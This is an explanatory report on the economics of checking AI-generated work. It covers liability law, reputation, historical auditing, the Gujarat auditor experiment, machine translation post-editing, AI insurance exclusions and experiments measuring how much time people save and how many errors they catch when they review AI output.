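In a revised version of the paper, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) recast the user as a physician, lawyer or architect whose client may suffer the harm. They keep the main conclusion that user liability is preferable only when it leads users to do checks that society needs.

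### What the law makes people pay for

The European Union has moved toward developer liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which entered into force in December 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to show that the producer was careless.

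The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic tool could therefore claim, but a client who sold shares because of a wrong profit margin would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law. The directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product, so whether the directive covers a chatbot's wrong answers is open to dispute. In terms of the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the directive gives developers a reason to improve their systems but gives professional users no new reason to check.

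The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have put more pressure on users of AI. Once a claimant had proved a fault, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the AI's harmful output. This central presumption was narrower than the presumption of fault for AI operators that De Chiara and colleagues describe. Without the directive, people harmed by someone's use of AI generally depend on national rules and may have to prove both carelessness and its effect, which is difficult when the only evidence of a skipped check is the lack of a record.

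The EU's AI Act instead sets duties in advance. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that people can oversee them, and organizations that use them must assign that oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority. These duties mostly make checking possible. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Most briefs, reports and computer code fall outside the high-risk categories.

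Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On either timetable, the duties have had at most four months to affect how much anyone checks.

In the United States, it is unsettled whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, also protects AI developers. De Chiara and colleagues give the argument for protection, that AI systems learn from other people's material, and the argument against it, that the systems produce the hallucinations themselves.

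Contracts also divide the cost of errors between developers and users. Some developers warn that their systems make mistakes and tell users to verify the output, which may shift part of the responsibility to the user. In 2023, Microsoft instead promised to protect paying customers from copyright lawsuits over material its AI generates, though this doesn't cover other errors, such as a wrong figure in an AI-written report. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could attract customers and also commit the company to avoiding infringements.

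### Whether reputation is enough

Even without this law, the risk of losing customers can be enough to make a firm check its work, but only if customers find enough of the errors. Suppose a client brings the analyst business worth 6,000 minutes and would leave after finding a serious error. If the client finds one missed error in ten, each missed error loses the analyst 600 minutes of business on average, which is enough to justify the full nine-minute check. If the client finds one in a hundred, the expected loss is 60 minutes and the analyst doesn't check.

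In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, a strong enough concern for reputation also keeps users checking when someone else pays the damages. It can even lead them to use and check a tool so unreliable that society would be better off if they didn't use it. But in their numerical example, the user would have to lose about 14 in reputation from a harmful project, more than two-thirds of the harm itself, before checking became worthwhile at any level of reliability. The example assumes a reputational loss of 4.

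Experiments with people suggest that reputation works better when customers can see what they got. Erlei and Meub report results from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which the same people traded repeatedly. When consumers couldn't see which treatment they had received, experts gave too little in 73 percent of the cases that needed the expensive treatment, and in 64 percent when consumers could recognize experts from earlier rounds. When consumers could see the treatment, recognizing the expert reduced the rate from 53 to 36 percent.

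Reputation was less dependable among the AI agents. Over 16 rounds, competition drove prices down and nearly all the AI consumers entered the market, but selfish experts kept cheating almost every time. When consumers could recognize these experts, they earned $55 as a group over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when they couldn't. They would have made about $102 by staying out of the market. With experts that had no stated goal, recognition raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184. The AI consumers mostly looked at prices and did little to punish dishonesty. People who let an AI agent choose a supplier may therefore lose some of the protection that repeat business gives them.

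Each consumer in these repeated markets knew only their own history with an expert. Public ratings or press coverage could give experts more reason to protect their reputation, because they would lose many other customers when one discovered an error. Large consulting firms are exposed to such publicity, yet KPMG and Deloitte both published reports containing fabrications. Firms with valuable reputations don't always check their work well enough, though nobody knows how many other errors these two caught because they had a reputation to protect.

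Reputation is therefore most likely to be enough for routine work that a customer buys often and can soon test, such as a script that either runs or crashes. It is weaker for a one-off report or for advice whose results take years to appear, and weakest when an error harms someone other than the customer. A landlord who is happy with a cheap AI tenant-screening service has little reason to drop it for wrongly rejecting an applicant, and the applicant can't switch to a competitor.

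## What older markets for checking show

Before 1933, no general federal law in the United States required companies to have their accounts audited, yet by then most companies with publicly traded shares hired an auditor. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the surviving annual reports of 1,528 of them. Fewer than 30 percent had an audit in 1900, and about 80 percent had one in 1933. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934, then made audits compulsory for companies on stock exchanges. By the paper's estimates, this raised the share of companies with an audit by at most 8 percentage points.

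The economist George Benston had found a similar pattern in 1969 for the New York Stock Exchange alone, where 82 percent of companies already had an audit in 1926. Most of the rise in audits came before April 1932, when the exchange began asking newly listing companies to commit to them, so only some of the later audits were not quite voluntary.

### Why companies paid to have their own accounts checked

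Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the standard explanation. Investors know that a manager may act against their interests, so they pay less for a company's shares and bonds to cover the expected losses and the cost of monitoring. An owner who manages the company therefore bears these costs. If lenders would spend $10,000 investigating a company and recover it through worse loan terms, but would accept audited accounts costing $4,000 instead, the owner saves $6,000 by hiring the auditor. Jensen and Meckling call the auditor's fee a bonding cost.

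The historical record fits this account fairly well. Chee Chow studied 165 companies from 1926 and found that large companies and those with more debt were more likely to have auditors. In *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, Watts and Zimmerman (1983) traced auditing back to English merchant guilds, centuries before any securities regulator. Companies also seem to have chosen their auditors with some care. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies favored auditors that specialized in their industry and had many clients, and an auditor with many clients has more to lose by covering up for one of them.

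Fear of lawsuits was probably not the main reason companies paid for audits before 1933. Until then, investors generally could not sue an auditor for ordinary carelessness because they had no contract with the auditor, so auditors faced little financial liability.

The annual reports cannot show how good the audits were. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented millions of dollars of inventory, which its auditors had never gone to look at. Auditors had once vouched for a company's financial position in their statements, but by then they were already increasingly giving only an opinion on whether it had followed accepted accounting principles.

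The same motive could lead a consulting firm to pay for checks on its AI-written reports if clients would pay less for unchecked ones. But a company's annual audit served thousands of investors at once, while the analyst's brief may have one reader. An outside audit of a sample of a firm's briefs would resemble a company audit more than a paid check on each brief would. Such audits might also take a long time to become normal. The share of American companies that hired an auditor took three decades to rise from 30 to 80 percent, and those that never hired one were on average larger and more profitable than the rest.

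### Why lenders check only some reports

A yearly audit is expensive for a small borrower. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when a lender should pay to check what a borrower has earned. In the model, only the borrower sees how much a project has earned, and anyone else has to pay for a check, which always reveals the true amount.

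Without a check, the borrower will report whatever figure leads to the smallest payment, so the payment must be the same in every unchecked case. A borrower who wants to pay less has to submit to a check. The best contract of this kind looks like an ordinary loan, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower defaults.

Suppose a project is equally likely to earn any amount from nothing to $200, the borrower owes $100, and a check costs $10. The lender checks only when earnings fall below $100, which happens half the time, so checks cost $5 per loan on average. If the lender took a share of the profits instead, it would have to check every borrower who reported low profits. Similarly, an insurer that doesn't cover small losses avoids the cost of investigating them.

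Townsend also shows that random checks can do better than checking every bad report. If a false report would save the borrower $100 and getting caught would cost $300, checking slightly more than one in four reports of low earnings makes lying lose money on average. In the example, that cuts the average cost of checking from $5 to about $1.25. This works only if the borrower has $300 to lose.

A borrower who reports a bad year gives the lender a reason to investigate. AI work is harder to check this way, because a brief with a wrong profit margin reads exactly like a correct one. An AI system can attach a confidence score to its output, and a low score may be a useful warning, but the system faces no penalty if the score is wrong. A better trigger for checking is how someone plans to use the output. For example, a bank could leave an AI summary of a loan application unread if it rejects the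 application early for other reasons, but check the summary before lending any money.

### When the audited company picks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law did require checks, but many of them were worthless. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose the right to audit for filing false reports.

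But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, when honest measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants. At half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, fees also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

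| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Audit readings just under the limit for airborne particles | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under that limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, in which plants paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that weren't paying them. The improvement therefore came mostly from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the experiment.

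The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of that drop, which is about half as large when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator punished the worst offenders most severely, so plants far above the limit had the most to gain from cleaning up.

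Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, their experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of higher pay or repeat visits. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

Like the plants in Gujarat, American companies in the 1920s chose and paid their own auditors. The American audits may have been more reliable because the companies wanted to convince investors who could put their money elsewhere, while the plants needed a document to file with a regulator that hardly read it. But the American audits may also look better than they were, since nobody repeated a random fifth of them to check the results.

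A law requiring an outside reviewer for every AI-written report could easily produce the old Gujarat system, with reviewers competing to be quick and agreeable. Repeat checks would be a cheap safeguard for citations and sums, where two careful people should get the same answer. They would work less well for a diagnosis or a legal strategy, where competent experts can disagree. Paying reviewers to match a second opinion in those cases might teach them to guess the second reviewer's answer. Someone also has to act on the results, as Gujarat's regulator did when it cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

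### Raw and edited translation

For years, translation customers have been able to buy the same machine output with or without a human check, which the trade calls post-editing. The 2017 international standard ISO 18587 distinguishes full post-editing, which should make the text as good as a human translation, from light post-editing, which only makes it understandable.

Human checking accounts for almost the whole price of edited machine translation. Google has charged about $20 to translate a million characters, or around 12 cents for 1,000 words. Rates for post-editing vary widely by language and subject, but six cents a word is fairly typical, and at that rate editing the same 1,000 words costs $60. Cheaper machine translation would therefore barely lower the price of the edited text.

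At those prices, buyers leave many machine translations unedited, including listings and customer reviews on shopping and travel sites and help pages for software. Contracts, package leaflets for medicines and advertising usually get an editor or a human translator, because a mistake in them can lead to a lawsuit or embarrass the company. The unedited text is often good enough, and a shopper who misreads a listing can usually return the item. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found in 2019 that a better machine translation system on eBay raised exports through the site by about 11 percent.

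European patent law follows something close to Townsend's rule. Anyone can read a machine translation of a patent, but it has no legal force. If the owner of a unitary patent, which covers many EU countries at once, accuses a company of infringement, the company can demand a full translation at the owner's expense. Under the regulation, this translation should not be done by machine. Owners therefore need the expensive translation only for the few patents that end in a dispute.

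Governments have sometimes required checks when the reader bears the risk and can't choose the translator. A 2024 US rule requires health care providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. Without it, a hospital might skip the review to save the $60, and a patient might misread the instructions for a medicine.

In 2025, machine translation spread to books and entertainment. Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, announced AI translation for publishers, with human review as an option. Amazon then launched Kindle Translate, which automatically checks a translated e-book for accuracy and lets the author publish it without previewing it. Many of those authors could not judge the translation anyway, and many of the books would otherwise not have been translated. In France, translators' groups protested in December that the publisher of Harlequin romances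 was replacing translators with software and freelance editors. People still checked those translations, but checking was a smaller job than translating.

Contracts did not always prevent unchecked work. In July 2025, viewers of an anime series on the streaming service Crunchyroll found the words "ChatGPT said" in the subtitles. The company said a supplier had broken its agreement by using AI. These cases indicate the direction of change in 2025, but not what share of translated text anyone edits. It is uncertain how much further the shift went in 2026.

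Translation is the older market closest to today's AI work, since a person checks text that a machine wrote. Checking will probably be harder in other domains. A bilingual editor can compare the translation with the original sentence by sentence, but someone checking a financial brief first has to find the right filing, and a doctor checking a clinical note may have no record of what the patient said.

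### From boilers to AI

Steam boiler explosions were once common enough to support an inspection industry. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. It spent a large part of its premiums on inspections, but they prevented claims that would have cost more. Some states later accepted an insurer's inspection in place of their own.

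Insurers of AI risk have mostly started by deciding what they won't pay for. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. It removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Of the two narrower exclusions, one applies to advertising claims and the other to finished products and completed work.

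By April 2026, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had joined AIG and W.R. Berkley in filing to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filings of such exclusions in state records by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. A year earlier there had been none. A filing may apply to many policies or to hardly any, so these counts don't show how many policies carry the exclusions.

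An insurance exclusion for AI can apply even when AI played only a small part in a job. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for a single estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer may refuse to pay. The broadest form of the exclusion, as described by Verisk, ISO's parent company, makes no exception for AI output that a person has checked, so under that form checking the estimate would not improve the contractor's cover.

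The analyst's client, who loses money but suffers no injury, would usually seek compensation through a different kind of policy, professional liability insurance. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading in those policies too.

Losing insurance cover can make a business more careful, but only if the business knows it has lost it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally argues that many businesses have lost their AI cover without buying a replacement. Her company sells evidence on AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in saying so. If she is right, the exclusions have given those businesses no new reason to check anything and have only made it less likely that someone harmed by an AI error will be compensated.

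Specialist insurers sell replacement policies that name AI risks explicitly, and *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) notes limits of tens of millions of dollars or more per organization. In Britain, some insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, while American insurers remain focused on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Rosanes reports, however, that no state-regulated product fills the gap for American contractors. When ISO dealt with cyber risks in the same way, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

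Whether explicit cover leads to more checking depends on what the insurer looks at. Bauer models a professional firm that promises to compensate clients if an AI error gets past its staff. The promise is cheaper for a firm whose people still have the skill to catch errors, so a large promise can help clients recognize such a firm. The range of jobs for which this works depends on

W + (1 + λ) × q × K

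where W is the firm's own capital, K is the amount the insurer can pay, λ (lambda) is the insurer's markup and q is the accuracy of its audit of the firm, from 0 to 1. Suppose the firm has $1 million, the insurer can pay $5 million and the markup is 20 percent. If the insurer never looks at how the firm works, the total is $1 million, as if there were no insurer. With an audit accuracy of 0.5, it is $4 million.

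The formula assumes that the firm and the insurer split the promise optimally, and Bauer has no data on how real insurers audit. In the model, if the insurer's findings leak to clients, a very accurate audit makes the promise unnecessary, because clients can see who passed.

Most of the American insurance market appears to be withdrawing from AI risk, and a small specialist market is paying for tests of AI systems, but neither appears to be paying for anyone to read the work AI produces. The closest equivalent to a boiler inspection would be a policy that covers a claim only if a person had reviewed the work, and that doesn't appear to be a standard condition in 2026. Insurers would also have trouble enforcing it, because people can easily sign a review form without reading the work.

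A boiler is a single object that changes little between visits, so an annual inspection covers a year of use. If a firm produces 10,000 AI-written briefs a year, checking each for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, which few premiums could cover. An insurer could instead check a random sample of 100 finished briefs in 50 hours. If all 100 were correct, the insurer could conclude, without relying on the firm's review forms, that the firm's error rate was probably below 3 percent.

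## Experiments on people checking AI work

The half hour it takes to check Lijo's brief is an invented figure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports measured checking times for much longer pieces of work. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by experts with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own jobs. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared an AI model's work with a person's, mostly without knowing which was which. On average, a person needed 404 minutes to do a task, by the experts' own estimates, and assessing the AI's version took 109 minutes, according to the grading software.

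Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how long a task would take an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the review, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the share of AI drafts that graders preferred to the person's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft and won 39 percent of the comparisons. That gives 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough does better, at 1.39 times.

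| Model | AI drafts preferred | Speedup, one draft | Speedup, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A speedup below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI. For GPT-5, drafting and reviewing take 28 percent as long as doing the task without AI, so asking for a draft saves time only if more than 28 percent of drafts are good enough.

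Newer models presumably succeed more often. If 80 percent of drafts were good enough, the expert would work 2.1 times as fast. But as Lijo points out, even a perfect model would make the expert at most about 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. OpenAI counted only the model's time when it announced that AI could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

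Experts would still have to redo or repair some AI drafts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from work at Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

The 1.12 figure probably understates the speedup from GPT-5, because it was calculated as if every draft that lost to a person's work were useless. Further experts most often rated the losing drafts acceptable but weaker than the person's version. Only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the drafts rated that poorly, the speedup would be about 2.2.

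However, the formula assumes that reviewers recognize every bad draft. Two GDPval graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, even though they could compare each AI draft with a finished human version, which a reviewer at work wouldn't have. About 3 percent of the ratings of losing drafts were "catastrophic", for reasons such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That is nearly 2 percent of all drafts, and the formula doesn't account for the harm if a reviewer misses one.

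### Developers who read every line

GDPval's speedups are calculated, whereas METR timed people doing their own work. In its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent.

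These developers had good reasons to check. The code went into projects they cared about, usually after another developer had reviewed it. Three-quarters of them said they read every line the AI wrote, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. In screen recordings, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, including about 11 for checking and cleanup. Checking alone therefore doesn't explain the slowdown.

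Lijo reanalyzed the trial and found that the slowdown was 19 percent for a typical task but 24 percent for total hours. The data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. Lijo also compared the time developers spent fixing their code after a colleague reviewed it, the trial's nearest equivalent to a count of escaped errors. They spent 14.9 minutes per task with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

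The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the developers in that trial used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR (2026) repeated the trial, starting in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

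METR believes the true savings were larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Others refused to take part. METR decided to change the design because a trial comparing work with and without AI needs people willing to work without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant used AI, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. All participants could measure their progress by running the script. Few briefs or reports can be tested so easily, so the result may not carry over to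 work that someone has to check by reading.

Workers' own estimates are higher still. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's employees, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Even an accurate estimate of a worker's own speed would leave out the time other people spend checking the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that code reviews took longer after firms adopted AI agents.

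### Faster and more often wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. Unlike METR's developers, who checked carefully and lost time, these consultants were 25 percent faster than the others on tasks that suited the model, and they did better work. However, they made more mistakes on a task the researchers had chosen in advance because it looked like ordinary consulting but GPT-4 handled it badly.

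| Consultants' results on that task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who had the introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes each, but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. By Lijo's calculation, using AI was therefore a net loss if a wrong answer did more than 47 minutes of damage, or 49 minutes for the consultants who had GPT-4 alone. A wrong recommendation to a real client could easily do more damage than that. In a trial of physicians, by contrast, those with GPT-4 took two minutes longer per case but reasoned better.

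The consultants' errors have at least two possible explanations. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check an answer in an experiment where no client could suffer. Lijo notes that the published results fit both. The difference matters to an employer because telling staff the model's true error rate would help only with the first problem. Addressing the second would require making staff bear more of the damage from their mistakes.

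### Raising the stakes

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what people stand to lose or what they know about the AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong directions depended on how hard the directions were to check and how much money was at stake. This supports the basic idea of Lijo's model, that people weigh the cost of a check against its benefit. But a maze is an easy case, because anyone can trace the path and see whether it leads out.

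Paying people to be accurate may work less well when they don't know the answer themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to, and some could consult an AI model. In one experiment, some participants also had money at stake and saw a reminder of the payment rule at every question. People with access to AI advice admitted ignorance less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate.

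Some offices have a junior employee check AI drafts and pass the doubtful ones to an expert. If AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know, fewer doubtful drafts will reach the expert. However, the stakes in the experiments were small compared with losing a client or a professional license, so the experiments can't show whether a large penalty would make people more careful.

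Time pressure has less predictable effects. In an experiment with logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that it changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and that people who tended to rely too much on AI used the help differently from others. The harm a deadline does may therefore depend on who is doing the work and how the AI presents its answers.

The most direct test of excessive trust would be to give people the same drafts but tell them different error rates, which could show how much such trust contributed to the consultants' problem. Lijo has done this with an AI reviewer, which checked less and missed more errors when its instructions overstated the drafts' reliability.

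### How much a reviewer can skip

GDPval's ceiling assumes that an expert reviews every draft in full. If experts could safely skip half of the review, the ceiling would rise from 3.6 to about 7. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much they could skip in six kinds of document work that financial firms do every day. Four AI models did each kind of work in three setups, and each of the 72 resulting configurations ran three times. Ahuja scored 5,093 separate elements of the output, such as a single fee or a yes-or-no answer.

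In the plain setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a passage and stated its confidence for each answer, and declined to answer if the document didn't contain the information. In the third, it then reread and corrected its work.

Ahuja's main measure is the review burden, the share of AI output that a person must still inspect to keep undetected errors below a set limit, here 1 percent of elements. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest model confidence and stops at a cutoff. Ahuja set the cutoff using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm might calibrate a tool during a trial period before relying on it.

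| | Plain tool | With sources and confidence | With a self-check as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Review burden | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Configurations that stayed within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average response time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

The figure for plain tools is 100 percent because Ahuja counts every answer as needing review when the reviewer has no confidence scores to show which ones to skip, however accurate the tool is. A firm that had audited enough of a tool's earlier work could reasonably skip some checks even without scores, by Lijo's argument about clean audits.

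Asking for sources and confidence scores halved the burden and required almost nothing extra, but three of the 20 configurations then let through more errors than the limit allowed. With the self-check, four configurations did so, only one more than without it, although Ahuja presents the self-check as the only setup that broke the limit. The self-check took nearly twice as long and produced no detectable gain in accuracy. Its burden of 44 percent is lower than the 47 percent that Ahuja calculated as the minimum for someone who already knew where the errors were, most likely because the reviewer sometimes stopped too soon.

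Confidence scores were a weak guide to which answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher score about 63 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For summaries of real financial filings the figure was 52 percent, so a reviewer who used the scores to decide what to read would have done little better than one who chose at random.

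Accuracy varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, all models and setups |
|---|---|
| Copying set fields from a fund document | 100% |
| Screening names against a list | 98.3% |
| Summarizing a long document | 96.4% |
| Classifying clients under EU financial rules | 88.9% |
| Comparing several documents | 88.1% |
| Reconciling account balances | 79.9% |

To reconcile an account, the model had to work out whether an opening balance and 15 to 24 transactions added up to the stated closing balance and, if not, by how much they were off. The low average is mostly due to one open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which scored 32 percent. The other three scored between 92 and 99 percent. The weak model did no better than chance at saying whether an account balanced, so someone who saw it get a single case right could easily have overrated it. Across all the tasks, 57 of the 72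 configurations passed a demonstration with one correct run, but only 32 met Ahuja's standard for use in a regulated firm.

Ahuja argues that AI is worth using where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, such as copying a field, and isn't where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. If so, accuracy is a poor guide to which work people will check. Reconciliation had the lowest score, but a spreadsheet can add up the transactions again with almost no effort. Classifying a client can require legal judgment, and the checker may get it wrong too. One of the answers Ahuja graded against was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct classifications, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake. The study's automated checks missed this, and Ahuja found it only after noticing an implausible result.

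Ahuja used a script to generate the documents for four of the six tasks, and they are tidier than real ones. The study also uses a hypothetical reviewer, who always notices the error when inspecting a wrong answer. That assumption becomes less realistic as errors become rarer.

### Checking month after month

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested how rarity affects checking, using a laboratory task that resembled baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If people check AI drafts in the same way, a more reliable model would still leave fewer errors in the finished work (3 per 1,000 drafts instead of 35 at these rates), but checking would catch a smaller share of the model's errors. Lijo's model doesn't include this effect, because κ stays the same however rare errors are.

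Most experiments also end before habits can form. An analyst who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts may only skim the next one, and a session of a few hours is too short to show this. METR's first two trials are a partial exception, because the developers worked on real projects over several months. But METR measured how long the work took, not the errors that remained in the finished software.

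The way researchers pay people can also remove the reason to skip a check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers paid participants by the hour to fact-check AI-written sentences in one-hour sessions, and encouraged them to put quality before quantity. This is a sensible way to measure how well people can check, but it doesn't show whether an analyst with five more briefs to finish by the evening would do so. Surveys don't settle the matter either. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed said that they check AI output, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did.

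A realistic trial would take a lot of work. A firm would need about 2,300 briefs in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new way of working lets errors through in 2 percent of briefs instead of 1 percent. At half an hour each, auditing all 4,600 would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Planting errors would reduce the number of briefs needed, but the firm would have to remove any that staff missed before the briefs reached clients, and staff who knew this might check less.

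A large firm could still run a useful trial by borrowing from the Gujarat experiment. It could let everyone use AI, randomly vary how often it audits each employee's finished work, tie part of their pay to the audit results, and count the errors that remain over a year. This would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because nobody would have to work without AI.

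## Whether machines can do the checking

Comparing two ways of working by auditing 4,600 briefs by hand would take 2,300 hours. An AI could review them all for about $80, based on the average cost of a session in Lijo's experiment. The experiment's 540 AI sessions, some for drafting and some for reviewing, cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than two cents each. If the AI's checks were good enough, checking might no longer be scarce.

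### A checklist on every document

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will attach machine-verified checklists to their documents. Several large language models (LLMs) would each confirm that the factual claims are accurate, the logic holds, the central idea is new and the writing is readable. Mathematicians and programmers already do something similar with proof checkers and software tests. Cunningham expects the practice to spread to tax returns, legal memos and insurance claims as the models get better at judging correctness. Cunningham also advises people to ask an AI for a way to verify each answer it gives.

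Cheap checking would also make AI drafts more valuable. Cunningham sketches this with a standard search problem, in which someone has to pay to learn what an idea is worth before using it, and then uses the best one found. Suppose each idea is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1,000. If a check costs $320, having ten ideas instead of one raises the average value, after paying for checks, from $180 to $200. If a check costs $20, the average rises from $480 to $792.

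Cunningham doesn't expect all checking to become cheap. People can judge a document's internal properties from the text, such as whether a joke is funny. External properties, such as whether a medical treatment works, depend on facts in the world. Cunningham argues that AI will make an author's reputation less important for internal properties and more important for external ones.

The first item on the sample checklist, whether the factual claims are accurate, is external. But some external facts are easy to check because a reliable record exists. A machine can find a company's revenue for last year in its filing within seconds, while no record can yet confirm a forecast of next year's revenue.

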